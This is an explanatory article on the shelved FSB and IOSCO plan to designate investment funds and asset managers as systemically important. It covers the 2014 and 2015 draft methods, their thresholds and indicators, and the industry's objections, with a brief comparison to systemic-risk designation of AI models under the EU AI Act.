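# The Abandoned Plan to Designate Asset Managers as Systemically Important, and What It Suggests for AI Developers

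## What it means to designate a firm as systemically important

Designating a financial firm as systemically important means officially naming it as one whose collapse would damage the whole financial system, and holding it to stricter rules for that reason. Governments began doing this after the 2008 financial crisis, starting with banks. In 2014 two international bodies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), set out to extend the practice to investment funds, and a year later to the companies that manage them. They published two drafts of a method for choosing which to designate, but met strong resistance and turned to rules on activities instead, and no fund or manager was ever designated.

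The Financial Stability Board (2015) defines a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI, as one whose distress or disorderly failure would seriously disrupt the financial system and the economy because of its size, complexity and ties to other firms. A global SIFI, or G-SIFI, is one whose failure would cause such disruption worldwide. The definition depends on how much harm a failure would cause, not on how likely it is, so a very safe firm can qualify. A footnote in the Board's first draft method for funds, *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014), explicitly sets aside the likelihood of failure.

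### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer provide normal lending, payments and trading. Suppose a hedge fund with $10 billion of its investors' money borrows another $40 billion from banks and buys $50 billion of corporate bonds. If the bonds lose a tenth of their value, the fund loses $5 billion, half of its investors' money, and still owes $40 billion against bonds now worth $45 billion. It now holds nine dollars of bonds for every dollar of investors' money, up from five.

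The banks insist on the old ratio, so the fund has to sell $20 billion of bonds quickly. Even if it gets a decent price, sales on that scale push the market down, and everyone else who owns the same bonds takes a loss, including firms that never dealt with the fund. If the price drops by another fifth, the fund's remaining $25 billion of bonds are worth only $20 billion, which is what it still owes. Any further loss falls on the banks.

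The damage in this example spreads through the fund's debts to its lenders and the forced sale of its assets. The Financial Stability Board listed both among the most likely ways for trouble to spread from a firm that is neither a bank nor an insurer, along with the loss of a service that customers cannot quickly replace. For instance, many businesses rely on specialist lenders for advances against unpaid invoices. If a large specialist lender stopped lending, banks would need time to learn how to make these loans before they could replace it.

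### Why governments wanted a list of names

In 2008 governments faced chains like this one among real firms, and paid to stop them. The Financial Stability Board's *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) states that authorities had far too often been forced to rescue such firms with public money. Rescues also create what economists call moral hazard. A firm that expects the state to save it has less reason to be careful, and so do its lenders.

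The proposed remedy was to identify the most important firms in advance and regulate them more strictly. The Financial Stability Board's *Reducing the moral hazard posed by systemically important financial institutions* (2010) called for these firms to hold more capital to absorb losses, face closer supervision, and plan with the authorities for their own orderly failure. The leaders of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, endorsed the framework at their Seoul summit in November 2010.

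A year later, in the *Cannes Summit Final Declaration* (2011), G20 leaders resolved that no financial firm should be "too big to fail" and that taxpayers should not bear the cost of winding one up. The Financial Stability Board (2011) published the first 29 names the same day, all of them banking groups. From 2016 the designated banks would need extra shareholders' capital worth between 1% and 2.5% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need between $10 billion and $25 billion. The FSB also set a 3.5% tier and left it empty to discourage banks from becoming more systemically important.

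The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores each large bank on thirteen indicators to determine which are systemically important, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks* (2025). The Basel Committee (2025) publishes each bank's figures and the global totals used to calculate the scores, so outsiders can check the result.

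The 2010 framework was meant to start with banks and later extend to insurers and other non-banks. At Cannes, G20 leaders asked for a method covering other non-bank firms by the end of 2012. The Financial Stability Board (2013) dealt with insurers first, naming nine of them. It coined the label "non-bank non-insurer", or NBNI, for the remaining firms, which include finance companies, securities brokers, investment funds and asset managers. The draft method for NBNI firms came out in January 2014, a year late, after the G20 had repeated its request.

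Neither the 2014 draft nor its 2015 successor proposed any firm for designation or any duties for designated firms. The FSB planned to write those duties once it had settled the method. The industry was therefore arguing about designation before anyone knew what it would require, with the extra capital demanded of banks as the obvious precedent.

### Who the FSB and IOSCO are

The G20 set up the FSB in April 2009 in response to the crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors from the G20 countries and from Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, along with international bodies. Many of them are prudential regulators, which are responsible for keeping firms and the financial system sound. IOSCO is the equivalent body for securities regulators, whose main concern is protecting investors and keeping markets fair. Its members oversee more than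 95% of the world's securities markets, according to *The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)*, a page by the Indian regulator SEBI. IOSCO led the drafting of the method for funds.

Neither body can order a firm to do anything. They issue standards, and national authorities apply them. The Financial Stability Board's *Work of the FSB* states that the organisation has no underlying treaty, that its policies are not legally binding, and that its members only commit to implementing them at home. The Board also makes decisions by consensus, according to its *Organisational Structure and Governance*, which gives a determined group of members considerable power to delay them.

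Even agreed standards can take many years to become law. The Basel Committee finished its post-crisis rules for banks in 2017, and the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that eight years later neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had put the last of them into force. A global list of systemic asset managers would also have depended on national authorities' willingness to act on it. In the United States, home to most of the largest managers, a domestic body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), held the legal power to place a non-bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The FSOC was considering at the same time whether asset managers were systemically important.

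### A bank, a fund and a manager

Much of the dispute concerned what kind of firm an asset manager is. A bank borrows from its depositors and lends the money out. It owns the loans and owes depositors a fixed sum regardless of how the loans perform. Losses on the loans therefore reduce the bank's own capital, and the bank fails if that capital runs out.

A fund is a pool of investments, and is usually a separate legal entity. Its investors own shares whose value moves with the fund's net asset value (NAV), which is its assets minus its debts. If a fund has no debts and its investments fall by 10%, its investors' shares also lose 10% of their value, but the fund has not defaulted on any obligation to them.

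An asset manager decides what a fund buys and collects a fee. It does not own the client money it invests, which is called its assets under management (AUM). *Are Big Asset Managers Systemic?*, a Money and Banking commentary written during the debate, reports that BlackRock, the largest manager in the world, managed more than $4 trillion for clients at the end of 2013. Its own balance sheet, after adjustments for client assets that accounting rules place there, was about $40 billion, or 1% of its AUM. Shareholders' money funded more than $26 billion of this.

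If the $4 trillion of assets BlackRock managed had lost a tenth of their value, its clients would have lost $400 billion. BlackRock would have earned less in fees, which generally depend on the value of the assets, but it would not have owed anyone the $400 billion. A bank that lost the same amount on $4 trillion of loans would almost certainly have been insolvent.

Funds can still cause harm. Most let investors withdraw at short notice, and some hold assets that are slow to sell, a combination known as liquidity mismatch. If investors fear that the easily sold assets will run out, each has a reason to leave before the others, much as depositors do in a bank run. A fund that borrows, like the invented one above, can also hurt its lenders. But the comparison does show that "designate the asset managers" could mean several things. The 2014 draft listed four options: a single fund, a family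 of similar funds, the management company alone, or the company together with everything it runs. It chose the first and invited comments on the rest.

Several big asset managers already belonged to designated groups. The ten largest at the end of 2012 included arms of State Street, BNY Mellon, J.P. Morgan and Deutsche Bank, and all four parents were on the first list of 29 designated banks. But a bank does not usually count its clients' funds in its own accounts, so designating the bank did not cover those funds. The Financial Stability Board therefore proposed to assess them separately.

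### Rules for firms, rules for activities

Designation is a form of entity-based regulation, which applies to a particular firm because of what it is and what its failure would do. Activity-based regulation applies to an activity or product, regardless of which firm is involved. For example, limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the house, for every lender, regulates an activity, while a minimum capital requirement regulates an entity because it measures a bank's capital against all of its lending.

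Entity-based and activity-based rules are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify a rule by what regulators look at when they set the requirement. The rule is activity-based if they look at one activity alone, and entity-based if they look at how several parts of a firm's balance sheet fit together. By that test, a rule that every fund must hold enough cash to repay departing investors is entity-based, even though it doesn't single out any fund and the FSB described its own programme for asset management as activity-based. Borio and colleagues think the distinction matters because heavy borrowing and liquidity mismatch are both combinations of activities, which regulators will tend to miss if they set rules for one activity at a time.

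Business can also move beyond the reach of either approach, as a diagram from the International Monetary Fund, IMF (2014), shows. Rules that cover only one type of firm miss an activity when it moves to another type, and rules that cover only one activity miss firms when they take up a different one.

An authority can designate every firm above a certain figure, or it can use supervisory judgment, meaning reasoned discretion to go beyond or against what the figures show. A numeric trigger is easy to check, but a firm can avoid it fairly easily by staying just below the threshold. Designation is harder to avoid when it rests on judgment, though it is also much easier to dispute because the firm can attack the reasoning.

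Regulators designate banks mainly using numerical measures. The Financial Stability Board expected judgment to play a bigger part for funds and asset managers, because regulators had patchy data on them, confidentiality laws often prevented regulators from sharing that data across borders, and the businesses differed too much to rank on one scale. A size threshold would determine only which funds and managers a national authority examined closely. The decision to designate one would rest on a written assessment.

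### From Seoul to the hold

The main dates are these:

- **November 2010:** G20 leaders endorse the SIFI framework in Seoul.
- **November 2011:** The FSB names 29 banks, and the leaders, meeting in Cannes, ask for a method for other non-banks.
- **July 2013:** The FSB names nine insurers.
- **8 January 2014:** The FSB and IOSCO publish the first NBNI draft, which covers finance companies, securities brokers and investment funds.
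- **4 March 2015:** They publish a second draft, which adds asset managers. The FSB starts a separate study of asset management activities the same month.
- **17 June 2015:** IOSCO announces, in IOSCO's *Meeting The Challenges Of A New Financial World* (2015), that its board wants a review of activities to come before any more work on designation.
- **30 July 2015:** The FSB puts off finishing the method, a decision that Central Banking's *FSB holds fire on non-bank G-Sifi designation amid backlash* linked to criticism from the industry.
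- **12 January 2017:** The FSB publishes 14 recommendations on asset management activities.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has not called the plan abandoned or announced its cancellation, but the word is accurate because no final method for asset managers followed. In July 2015 the FSB said it would finish the method after its study of activities, focusing on any risk from individual firms that the activity rules could not address. That November, Greg Medcraft, who chaired IOSCO, told a fund industry audience that the designation work was "on hold" (Medcraft (2015), in *IOSCO and FSB’s work on asset management and liquidity*). When the recommendations came out, the Financial Stability Board (2017) repeated its intention to finish the method but set no date. IPE's *FSB tweaks asset management plan, but G-SIFI thrust frustrates* reported that the industry was "troubled" to find the idea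 still under consideration.

The FSB suspended its yearly naming of systemic insurers from 2020 and announced in 2022 that it was ending the exercise. The Financial Stability Board's *The FSB reaffirms its decision to use IAIS Holistic Framework assessments* (2025) confirmed the decision after a review, but kept the option of publicly identifying a particular insurer as systemically important. The FSB has made no such announcement for funds and managers, whose designation has formally been postponed for more than eleven years.

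The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because some AI laws also let officials use their judgment to single out models or developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", and the company that provides it then has extra duties. Officials drafted a similar power over asset managers but shelved it before using it on any of them. AI developers have the same reasons to resist being named, though the Commission has a legal power to designate that the FSB never had.

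## How the 2014 and 2015 methods would have worked

The 2014 and 2015 drafts describe much the same procedure. A size threshold would first limit the review to the largest entities. Officials in each entity's home country would then assess it using a list of indicators. An international group would compare these written assessments before the FSB published any names.

The 2014 draft applied this procedure to individual funds. More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on it, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and many wanted more attention to funds that borrow heavily. The 2015 draft therefore brought borrowing into the test for funds. It also introduced a separate test for managers, although the comments had generally favoured looking at funds alone. The two tests would have run independently, so the FSB could have designated a fund without its manager, or a manager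 without any of its funds.

### How trouble could spread

Both drafts identify three channels through which an entity's trouble could spread: losses for its lenders and trading partners (the counterparty channel), hurried asset sales (the asset liquidation channel) and the loss of a service that is hard to replace (the critical service channel).

For funds, the counterparty channel depends mainly on leverage, which means taking larger positions than the investors' own money would buy. A fund can do this by borrowing or using derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of something else. A derivative can give a fund the gains and losses on $1 billion of bonds in return for a much smaller deposit. If the bonds fall in price, the bank on the other side of the contract asks for a bigger deposit (a "margin call"), and a fund that can't pay may leave the bank with a loss.

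The Financial Stability Board gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The audit office of the US Congress found that the fund built positions large enough to threaten the financial system, mainly because its lenders did not enforce their own risk limits.

A fund may have to sell assets quickly because its lenders or investors want their money back. Trouble at one fund could also frighten investors in others with similar holdings. One of the main disputes was whether a single fund could disrupt a market in this way, and the FSB acknowledged that most of the research concerned funds as a group.

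In 2014 the FSB did not apply the critical service channel to funds, because investors can usually find a similar fund. It changed this position in its 2015 draft. It said that a fund might have a very unusual strategy, or that other traders might depend on it to buy and sell certain derivatives, and it invited evidence that such funds existed.

The channels work differently for managers. Managers generally owe little, but some make promises of their own. For example, funds often lend shares to other investors for a fee, and the manager may arrange the loan and promise to compensate the fund if the borrower fails to return the shares. If a large borrower failed, a manager could owe money on many of these promises at once.

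A manager's own assets are usually too small for their sale to disturb a market. The FSB was more concerned about how clients would react to trouble at the firm. A lawsuit, the departure of important staff or a computer failure might lead clients to withdraw money from its funds, which would then have to sell assets. Some managers also supply prices or risk-management systems to other financial firms, which might struggle to replace these services quickly.

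### The thresholds

The first filter, called the materiality threshold, was meant to reduce the number of entities to something officials could manage. The FSB proposed these figures:

| Type of entity | 2014 draft | 2015 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional funds | $100 billion of net AUM | **Option 1:** $30 billion of NAV and leverage of three times NAV, or $100 billion of net AUM whatever the leverage. **Option 2:** $200 billion of gross AUM, unless the fund can show that it is not dominant in its markets |
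| Hedge funds | $100 billion of net AUM, or gross notional exposure above a figure to be set between $400 billion and $600 billion | $400 billion of gross notional exposure, for all private funds |
| Asset managers | No test | $100 billion of assets on the manager's own balance sheet, or $1 trillion of AUM, or the two in combination |

For a fund, net AUM equals NAV. Gross AUM also counts what the fund has bought with borrowed money. "Private funds" include hedge funds, private equity funds and venture capital funds, and the 2015 draft calls all other funds "traditional". Both drafts set a simpler test of $100 billion in balance-sheet assets for finance companies and securities brokers.

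#### Gross notional exposure

Gross notional exposure (GNE) is the total value of a fund's long positions (bets that a price will rise) and short positions (bets that it will fall). Derivatives count at the value of the assets they refer to. Suppose a hedge fund has $15 billion of investors' money. It holds $100 billion of government bonds, has bet against $100 billion of very similar bonds to profit from a small difference in price, and has derivatives that refer to another $250 billion of assets. Its GNE is $450 billion, or 30 times its NAV.

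The fund would be very unlikely to lose close to $450 billion. Its two bond positions largely cancel out, because a fall in bond prices that hurts one will help the other. GNE does not account for this, and some commenters on the first draft wanted a figure that did. The Financial Stability Board replied that regulators lacked detailed enough data to make the adjustment, that funds could not manipulate the gross figure through hedging, and that hedges can fail in a crisis.

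The calculation makes one adjustment, for options and similar contracts whose prices move less than the price of the asset they are based on. An option on $1 billion of shares counts as $500 million if it gains or loses half as much as the shares do.

#### Leverage and size

Option 1 for traditional funds would seldom have worked as a test of leverage in the United States. American law requires a mutual fund, the standard type of fund for ordinary savers, to hold assets worth at least three times what it borrows from banks. A fund with $30 billion of investors' money can therefore borrow at most $15 billion, which gives it $45 billion of assets. That is one and a half times its NAV, but Option 1 required three times.

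For American mutual funds, then, Option 1 was effectively just its backstop of $100 billion in net assets, the test the FSB had proposed in 2014. The FSB included the backstop so that it could examine very large funds even if they had no debts, in case their asset sales could disrupt a market.

#### The two ratios

Option 2 set a higher threshold, $200 billion of gross assets, and a fund above it could avoid further study by showing that it was not a "dominant player" in its markets. The Financial Stability Board suggested two measures of dominance. The substitutability ratio compares a fund's trading in a type of asset with all trading in that asset on the same day. The fire-sale ratio compares the fund's total holdings with a day's trading, to show how easily the market could absorb them under stress. A fund with a substitutability ratio below 0.5% or a fire-sale ratio below 5% might be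 excused.

The fire-sale limit was very strict if it meant what it appears to mean. A fund with $200 billion of assets and no debt would be under the 5% limit only if its market traded more than $4 trillion a day, and no stock market traded close to that much in 2015. A fund that invested in shares would have had to rely on the substitutability ratio.

That would have been easy for an index fund, which buys the shares on a published list, such as the 500 largest American companies, and trades little after that. A footnote in the 2015 draft acknowledged that major index funds might escape under Option 2. Low trading on an ordinary day doesn't show how much a fund would have to sell if its investors suddenly wanted their money back. The fire-sale ratio measures that more directly, but Option 2 excused funds that passed either test.

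The FSB had not decided how to define a dominant player and asked for suggestions. It also invited views on a simpler version of Option 2, with the same $200 billion figure and no exemption.

#### Two ways to measure a manager

The two tests for managers addressed different risks. A manager doesn't need a large balance sheet to invest other people's money, so one with $100 billion of its own assets probably does something else too, such as lending or trading. The $1 trillion test measured how much money clients might move if they lost confidence in the firm.

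The FSB saw problems with using either the balance sheet or assets under management (AUM) to measure a manager's size. A balance sheet may leave out affiliated companies and promises such as guarantees on share loans, and unlisted managers publish less about their finances. AUM figures are easier to find but give little information about what the manager itself owes.

The FSB proposed using the two tests "either exclusively or in combination", which left open whether a manager would have to meet one or both. The choice would have mattered for BlackRock, whose figures for the end of 2013 were more than four times the AUM threshold but less than half the balance-sheet one.

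### Four invented cases

Four invented entities show how much depended on the choice of test:

- **An index fund** has $400 billion of American shares and no debt. It trades $500 million of shares on an average day, in a market that trades $250 billion.
- **A leveraged fund** that is open to the public has $40 billion of investors' money and has borrowed $90 billion. It is based outside the United States, where an American mutual fund's borrowing limit does not apply.
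- **A hedge fund** has $15 billion of investors' money and the $450 billion of GNE described above.
- **A manager** invests $2 trillion for its clients and has $30 billion of assets of its own.

| Entity | 2014 draft | 2015 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Assessed | Assessed under Option 1, excused under Option 2 |
| Leveraged fund | Not assessed | Assessed under Option 1, not assessed under Option 2 |
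| Hedge fund | Assessed only if the FSB set the figure at $450 billion or below | Assessed |
| Manager | No test for managers | Assessed on AUM, not assessed on its balance sheet |

The index fund easily exceeds the 2014 threshold and the size backstop in Option 1. It is also twice as large as Option 2 requires, but it accounts for only 0.2% of total daily trading, so its manager can argue that it is not dominant. The simpler version of Option 2 would not allow that argument.

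The leveraged fund has $130 billion of assets, more than three times its NAV. The 2014 draft would have missed it because it counted only the $40 billion that belongs to investors. Option 1 was designed to catch funds like this one. Option 2 also counts borrowed money, but its $200 billion threshold is well above the fund's $130 billion.

Both traditional funds therefore fall within Option 1 but not Option 2. An industry that wanted a short list had good reason to prefer Option 2, but neither option would have guaranteed a fund's exclusion, because national authorities could add entities below the threshold if they thought them potentially systemic.

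### Which managers were likely to qualify

The FSB did not say which managers would cross its thresholds. *Systemic Designation for Non-Bank/Non-Insurance Companies* (2015), a briefing that the Washington consultancy Federal Financial Analytics published eight days after the second draft, concluded that only American managers would. The consultancy expected this to cause political trouble in the United States, where managers could complain that the rules disadvantaged them against foreign competitors.

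In their response to the consultation, the finance researchers Thierry Roncalli and Guillaume Weisang also counted Amundi of France and Deutsche Bank's asset management arm among the likely candidates.

Another rule in the drafts makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. National authorities were to exclude any subsidiary of a bank or insurer that had already gone through the equivalent assessment and whose supervisors covered the whole group. Crédit Agricole, Amundi's majority owner, and Deutsche Bank were both already on the list of systemic banks. Both managers might have crossed the $1 trillion threshold and then been excluded at the next stage.

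The same rule would probably have excluded the asset management arms of State Street, J.P. Morgan and BNY Mellon, though the funds they ran could still have been considered for designation. Most of the managers left for detailed study would have been American firms that did not belong to a designated bank or insurer, such as BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity.

The Financial Stability Board also proposed to leave out state-owned financial institutions and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, because governments own and guarantee them. It proposed to leave out pension funds too, on the grounds that they invest for the long term and often hire asset managers that the method would already cover.

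### The five factors

Once an entity was in the pool, its home authority would have judged how much damage its failure could do, using five "impact factors" similar to those for banks. The Financial Stability Board proposed nine indicators for managers, spread across these factors:

- **Size:** how much client money the firm manages, and how large its own balance sheet is.
- **Interconnectedness:** how many others would lose money if it failed. The indicators are the firm's own capital as a share of its assets and commitments, and the guarantees it has given.
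- **Substitutability:** how hard it would be to replace. One indicator is the firm's share of the revenue in any other business it runs, such as supplying prices. The other is its share of all the money invested in a particular strategy.
- **Complexity:** how hard it would be to wind up. Officials would look at the firm's corporate structure and at how easily another manager could take over its contracts.
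- **Global activity:** how many countries it operates in. Officials could also use the share of its clients who live abroad.

The list of indicators for funds was longer, and it grew from 16 in 2014 to 22 in 2015. Most of the additions concerned borrowing and cash. The new indicators included how much cash a fund had available to meet margin calls and whether any of its investors were systemically important banks or insurers.

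One of the complexity indicators measures liquidity mismatch. The Financial Stability Board first defined it as the average number of days a fund needs to sell its assets, divided by the average number of days before investors can get their money back. A fund that needs 20 days to sell its bonds and repays investors within one day scores 20. The 2014 draft warned that the result depends on the data, because a fund that can sell its bonds in 20 days in a normal market may need much longer in a crisis. The 2015 version replaced the single average with comparisons over several periods.

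Another 2014 indicator was whether fewer than ten firms in the world followed the same strategy as the fund. In 2015 the FSB replaced it with a comparison between the fund and the size of the market it invests in.

None of the indicators had a weight or a threshold, and authorities could also consider anything else that seemed relevant. If the manager with $2 trillion had given no guarantees and its clients could easily move to a competitor, its home authority might well decide that it was not systemic. A manager half its size might be a stronger candidate if it had guaranteed $200 billion of share loans and supplied prices that hundreds of banks relied on.

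### From the first list to the last

The Financial Stability Board set out seven steps for turning the pool into a final list, and they changed little between the two drafts:

1. The FSB and IOSCO set up an international oversight group, made up mainly of officials from their member countries.
2. The group compiles the "Stage 0" lists, which contain every entity above the thresholds, sorted by type. It may also collect names from just below the line, to catch errors and firms that have tried to stay under it.
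3. The group assigns each entity to the country where it has its headquarters.
4. The home authority draws up a "Stage 1" list. It removes subsidiaries that another assessment already covers and adds any smaller entities that worry it. It then gathers data on each entity and writes a "Narrative Assessment", which goes through all the indicators and explains how a failure would spread.
5. The home authority sends the group its assessments and recommends which entities to designate. The group checks that countries are applying the method consistently, and may ask for more analysis or consult other countries where the entity does a lot of business.
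6. The home authority considers the group's comments and makes a preliminary decision, with reasons if it decides against designation. An FSB committee reviews the results, as does IOSCO's board in the case of funds and managers.
7. The FSB and the national authorities agree on the final list, and the FSB publishes it. They repeat the whole exercise every year.

Almost all of this process would have been confidential, including the Stage 0 and Stage 1 lists and the full assessments. Members of the oversight group might have had to sign confidentiality agreements covering them. Under the 2014 draft, the public would have seen only an alphabetical list of names. The 2015 draft added a published summary of the assessment for each designated entity, but not for those the authorities had cleared.

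National authorities could consult the entity they were assessing, but the drafts did not require them to. A manager could in principle have gone through the process without a chance to correct a mistake, unless its national law gave it a right to be heard.

Under the proposals, the home authority had the most influence because it wrote the assessment and made the recommendation and the preliminary decision. The oversight group could question its conclusions but not replace them. The final list also needed the agreement of the FSB and the national authorities, so it would have been hard to designate a manager over its home authority's objections. Since most of the largest managers were American, much would have depended on US officials.

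### Why judgment counted for more than with banks

The Basel Committee can score banks because banks report comparable figures. Regulators of funds and finance companies had traditionally focused on how these firms treated their customers, and many had never collected the data needed to measure a threat to the financial system.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) discovered how large the gaps in data were when it tested its ideas on finance companies in early 2013. It asked member countries for data on their three largest finance companies, and reported that some sent detailed figures but others had very little. Some countries had no regulatory regime for finance companies, and some authorities held useful data that they could not legally share.

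Funds presented similar problems. Anyone could look up a fund's net assets, but its gross notional exposure and the time it would need to sell its holdings were not public, and in some countries even the regulator did not receive these figures. Several indicators were available for hedge funds but not for traditional funds.

The written assessment was meant to make up for missing figures, because an authority that could not share a fund's data might still be able to explain its reasoning. The oversight group was meant to keep countries from reasoning in very different ways.

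But the group would have faced the same gaps. Authorities had to attach supporting data only where the law allowed it, so the group might sometimes have had to review a conclusion without seeing that data. If one country designated a fund and another cleared a similar one, the group could not always have told whether the funds differed or officials had judged them differently.

Federal Financial Analytics doubted that such a general method could produce a global list like the one for banks, or that countries would act on it. The consultancy thought the second draft was less prescriptive than the first, partly to reduce opposition. As a result, asset managers could not tell from the draft whether they were likely to be designated.

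### The method first, the duties second, the names last

The FSB planned the work in three phases. It would finish the method by the end of 2015, then decide what extra duties designated entities should have, and only then begin to assess entities for designation. The second and third phases had no dates. The FSB also intended to review the method at least every three years, partly because new kinds of firm might need tests of their own.

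This order made some sense, because the Financial Stability Board wanted the duties to target the particular risks that designated entities posed. A fund with too much debt needs a different remedy from a manager whose pricing service is hard to replace.

The Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, argued that regulators already knew what to do about a systemic bank, such as requiring it to hold more capital. For funds and managers, it said in comments reported by The Trade, it was "far from clear what the appropriate policy measures should be". Federal Financial Analytics expected countries that adopted the method to impose significant capital and liquidity requirements, and perhaps rules on how to wind up a failing firm, but was unsure whether many of them had the legal power to do so.

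The oversight group was to be set up at the start of the third phase, but the FSB and IOSCO stopped work on designation during the first phase. No Stage 0 list was compiled.

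## The argument that asset managers are not systemic

Besides objecting to the thresholds, BlackRock and the industry's trade associations thought regulators had applied a method built for banks to firms that cannot fail the way banks do. BlackRock's *Comments on the Consultative Document (2nd)* (2015), a letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), makes the fullest case. The company went through the FSB's three channels and five impact factors and concluded that none of them applied to an asset manager. Its one concession about funds was that those with very high debts could endanger their lenders, and it wanted to address that risk by limiting how much any fund may borrow.

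The argument rests on six claims. Managers invest other people's money, so clients bear the losses. Most funds open to the public borrow little. Clients can easily replace a manager. The sales that follow when investors leave a fund are small compared with ordinary trading. Bank-style capital requirements would not reduce the risks that remain. Designating one fund as systemic would only send its investors to a rival.

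### Clients bear the losses

BlackRock added legal detail to the basic point that a manager does not owe clients for their losses. A separate company, the custodian, holds the clients' assets, so the manager's creditors have no claim on them if the manager goes bankrupt. The manager is also not a party to the trades it arranges. If it buys a derivative for a pension fund, the contract is between the fund and the bank that sold the derivative.

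Haldane (2014), in *The age of asset management*, accepted most of this argument. He was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and his speech was partly a warning about the industry's growth, but he called managers largely "insolvency-remote". He put BlackRock's own assets at $9 billion, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets.

The guarantees that some managers give on share loans are an exception, though BlackRock's figures suggest a small one. At the end of 2014 it had guaranteed loans of securities worth $145.7 billion, for which the borrowers had put up $155.8 billion of collateral. If a borrower with a tenth of these loans had defaulted, and the shares it had borrowed had risen by 15% while the collateral kept its value, replacing the shares would have cost about $16.8 billion. The collateral would have covered $15.6 billion of that, and BlackRock would have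 owed its clients about $1.2 billion. It kept $2 billion in reserve for such claims and said it had never had to pay one.

Managers also sometimes cover losses they have no obligation to cover. In 2008, some financial groups gave emergency support to their money market funds and other bond funds to protect their reputations, according to *The Asset Management Industry and Financial Stability* (Oura, Arregui, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2015), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

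The agency argument is weaker about who decides what to buy and sell. BlackRock stressed that clients choose how much to put into shares, bonds or emerging markets, and that their choices drive the flow of money. Oura and colleagues split the changes in American mutual funds' holdings of individual securities between 2005 and 2014 into the part that came from investors adding or withdrawing money and the part that came from managers rearranging their portfolios. They found that managers' decisions accounted for about 70% of the variation.

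The two claims are compatible, because BlackRock was talking about broad types of asset and the IMF about particular securities. The IMF study also points out that managers respond to what investors reward. Still, a firm that makes most of the trading decisions can move prices with money that belongs to someone else. Money and Banking argued during the debate that acting as an agent doesn't rule out systemic risk, because investors can run even from a fund that owes them no fixed sum.

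### Most public funds borrow little

American and European law both restrict borrowing by funds that ordinary savers can buy. Hedge funds and private equity funds, which account for most of the heavy borrowing, held only 3% and 5% respectively of the money asset managers ran at the end of 2013, according to the IMF study. BlackRock concluded that regulators should look for high leverage first, whatever a fund's size, because a small fund with large debts could do more harm than a huge fund with none.

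Limits on borrowing don't cover leverage through derivatives, and funds disclosed little about their derivatives. Tim Adam and André Guettler, whose research Oura and colleagues cited, studied American corporate bond funds and found that the share using credit default swaps rose from 20% in 2004 to 60% in 2008. These swaps work like insurance against a company failing to pay its debts, but the funds mostly used them to take more risk.

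A lack of debt doesn't rule out forced sales either. Haldane thought the size of asset managers mattered, even if the risk of their failing did not. If a large fund in trouble sold quickly, prices could fall well below the assets' long-run value, and the losses might lead other investors to withdraw. He acknowledged that there were few past examples, most of them in small parts of the financial system. But he didn't find this very reassuring, since the industry was growing and buying assets that were harder to sell.

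Low borrowing is therefore good evidence that most funds will not bring down their lenders. It has much less bearing on forced sales, which depend on how quickly investors withdraw their money and what the funds own.

### Managers are easy to replace

Clients change managers frequently, sometimes within 24 hours according to BlackRock. They often do so without selling anything, because the custodian keeps the assets and takes instructions from the new manager.

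BlackRock gave several examples of managers that got into trouble without harming markets. In 2003 the founder of Strong Capital Management, which ran about $42 billion, was implicated in trading abuses, and Wells Fargo later took over its funds. After a similar scandal at another firm, Pilgrim Baxter, its funds lost more than a third of their assets in a year. BlackRock knew of no forced sales in either case.

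Its biggest example was PIMCO, a bond manager whose best-known investor, Bill Gross, resigned in September 2014. Clients withdrew $48 billion from the firm in October, and $68 billion left its Total Return Fund in the four months to January 2015. The money went to more than half a dozen competitors, and bond markets kept functioning normally.

These cases offer limited reassurance. Strong Capital managed about 4% of the FSB's proposed $1 trillion threshold, so its closure is little evidence of what would happen if a firm a hundred times larger closed. PIMCO was large enough, but it did not fail. One reason markets coped, according to Oura and colleagues, is that bond funds as a whole were still taking in more money than they paid out. An investor who leaves PIMCO for another bond fund still wants to own bonds. If investors had been leaving bonds altogether, rival funds would not have been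 buying.

The IMF study also tested whether trouble at one fund spreads to others with the same manager. It identified 18 episodes in which a big manager's largest fund had far larger withdrawals than similar funds, and compared the manager's other funds with their competitors over three months. The other funds did significantly worse in ten of the episodes, better in three, and about the same in five. The study concluded that the effect was real but weak. This is some of the little evidence available on trouble at a single manager, and it modestly supports the FSB's concern about reputation.

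Services other than investing may be harder to replace. BlackRock sells a risk-management system called Aladdin to other financial firms. Its letter lists many competing products, but that doesn't show that hundreds of institutions could all switch in the same week. Money and Banking suggested that one huge manager might be riskier than many small ones running identical funds. If so, it said, supervisors should look at the manager's computer systems and procedures rather than at its balance sheet or how much money it manages.

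### Withdrawals are small beside market trading

Many commenters on the first draft told the Financial Stability Board that investment funds could not cause a global fire sale. They said that the shares and bonds that funds sell to repay investors are usually a small part of total trading, and that flows in and out of mutual funds are not directly correlated with large price movements.

BlackRock pointed to firms that had survived very large withdrawals. The American Funds lost $82 billion in 2011, nearly 9% of their assets. Fidelity's Magellan Fund shrank from $110 billion in 2000 to $15 billion at the end of 2013. Both managers remained among the industry's leaders. But Magellan had 13 years to adjust, and a fund can usually sell shares in large companies fairly easily. A fund whose assets have few buyers would find large withdrawals harder to meet.

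Oura and colleagues found that fund flows do affect prices in such markets. They used weekly data and looked only at flows that earlier flows did not predict, since traders would already have allowed for the rest. When investors unexpectedly pulled money out of emerging market funds, prices fell in the same week. The evidence was weaker for American municipal bonds and for the bonds of riskier American companies.

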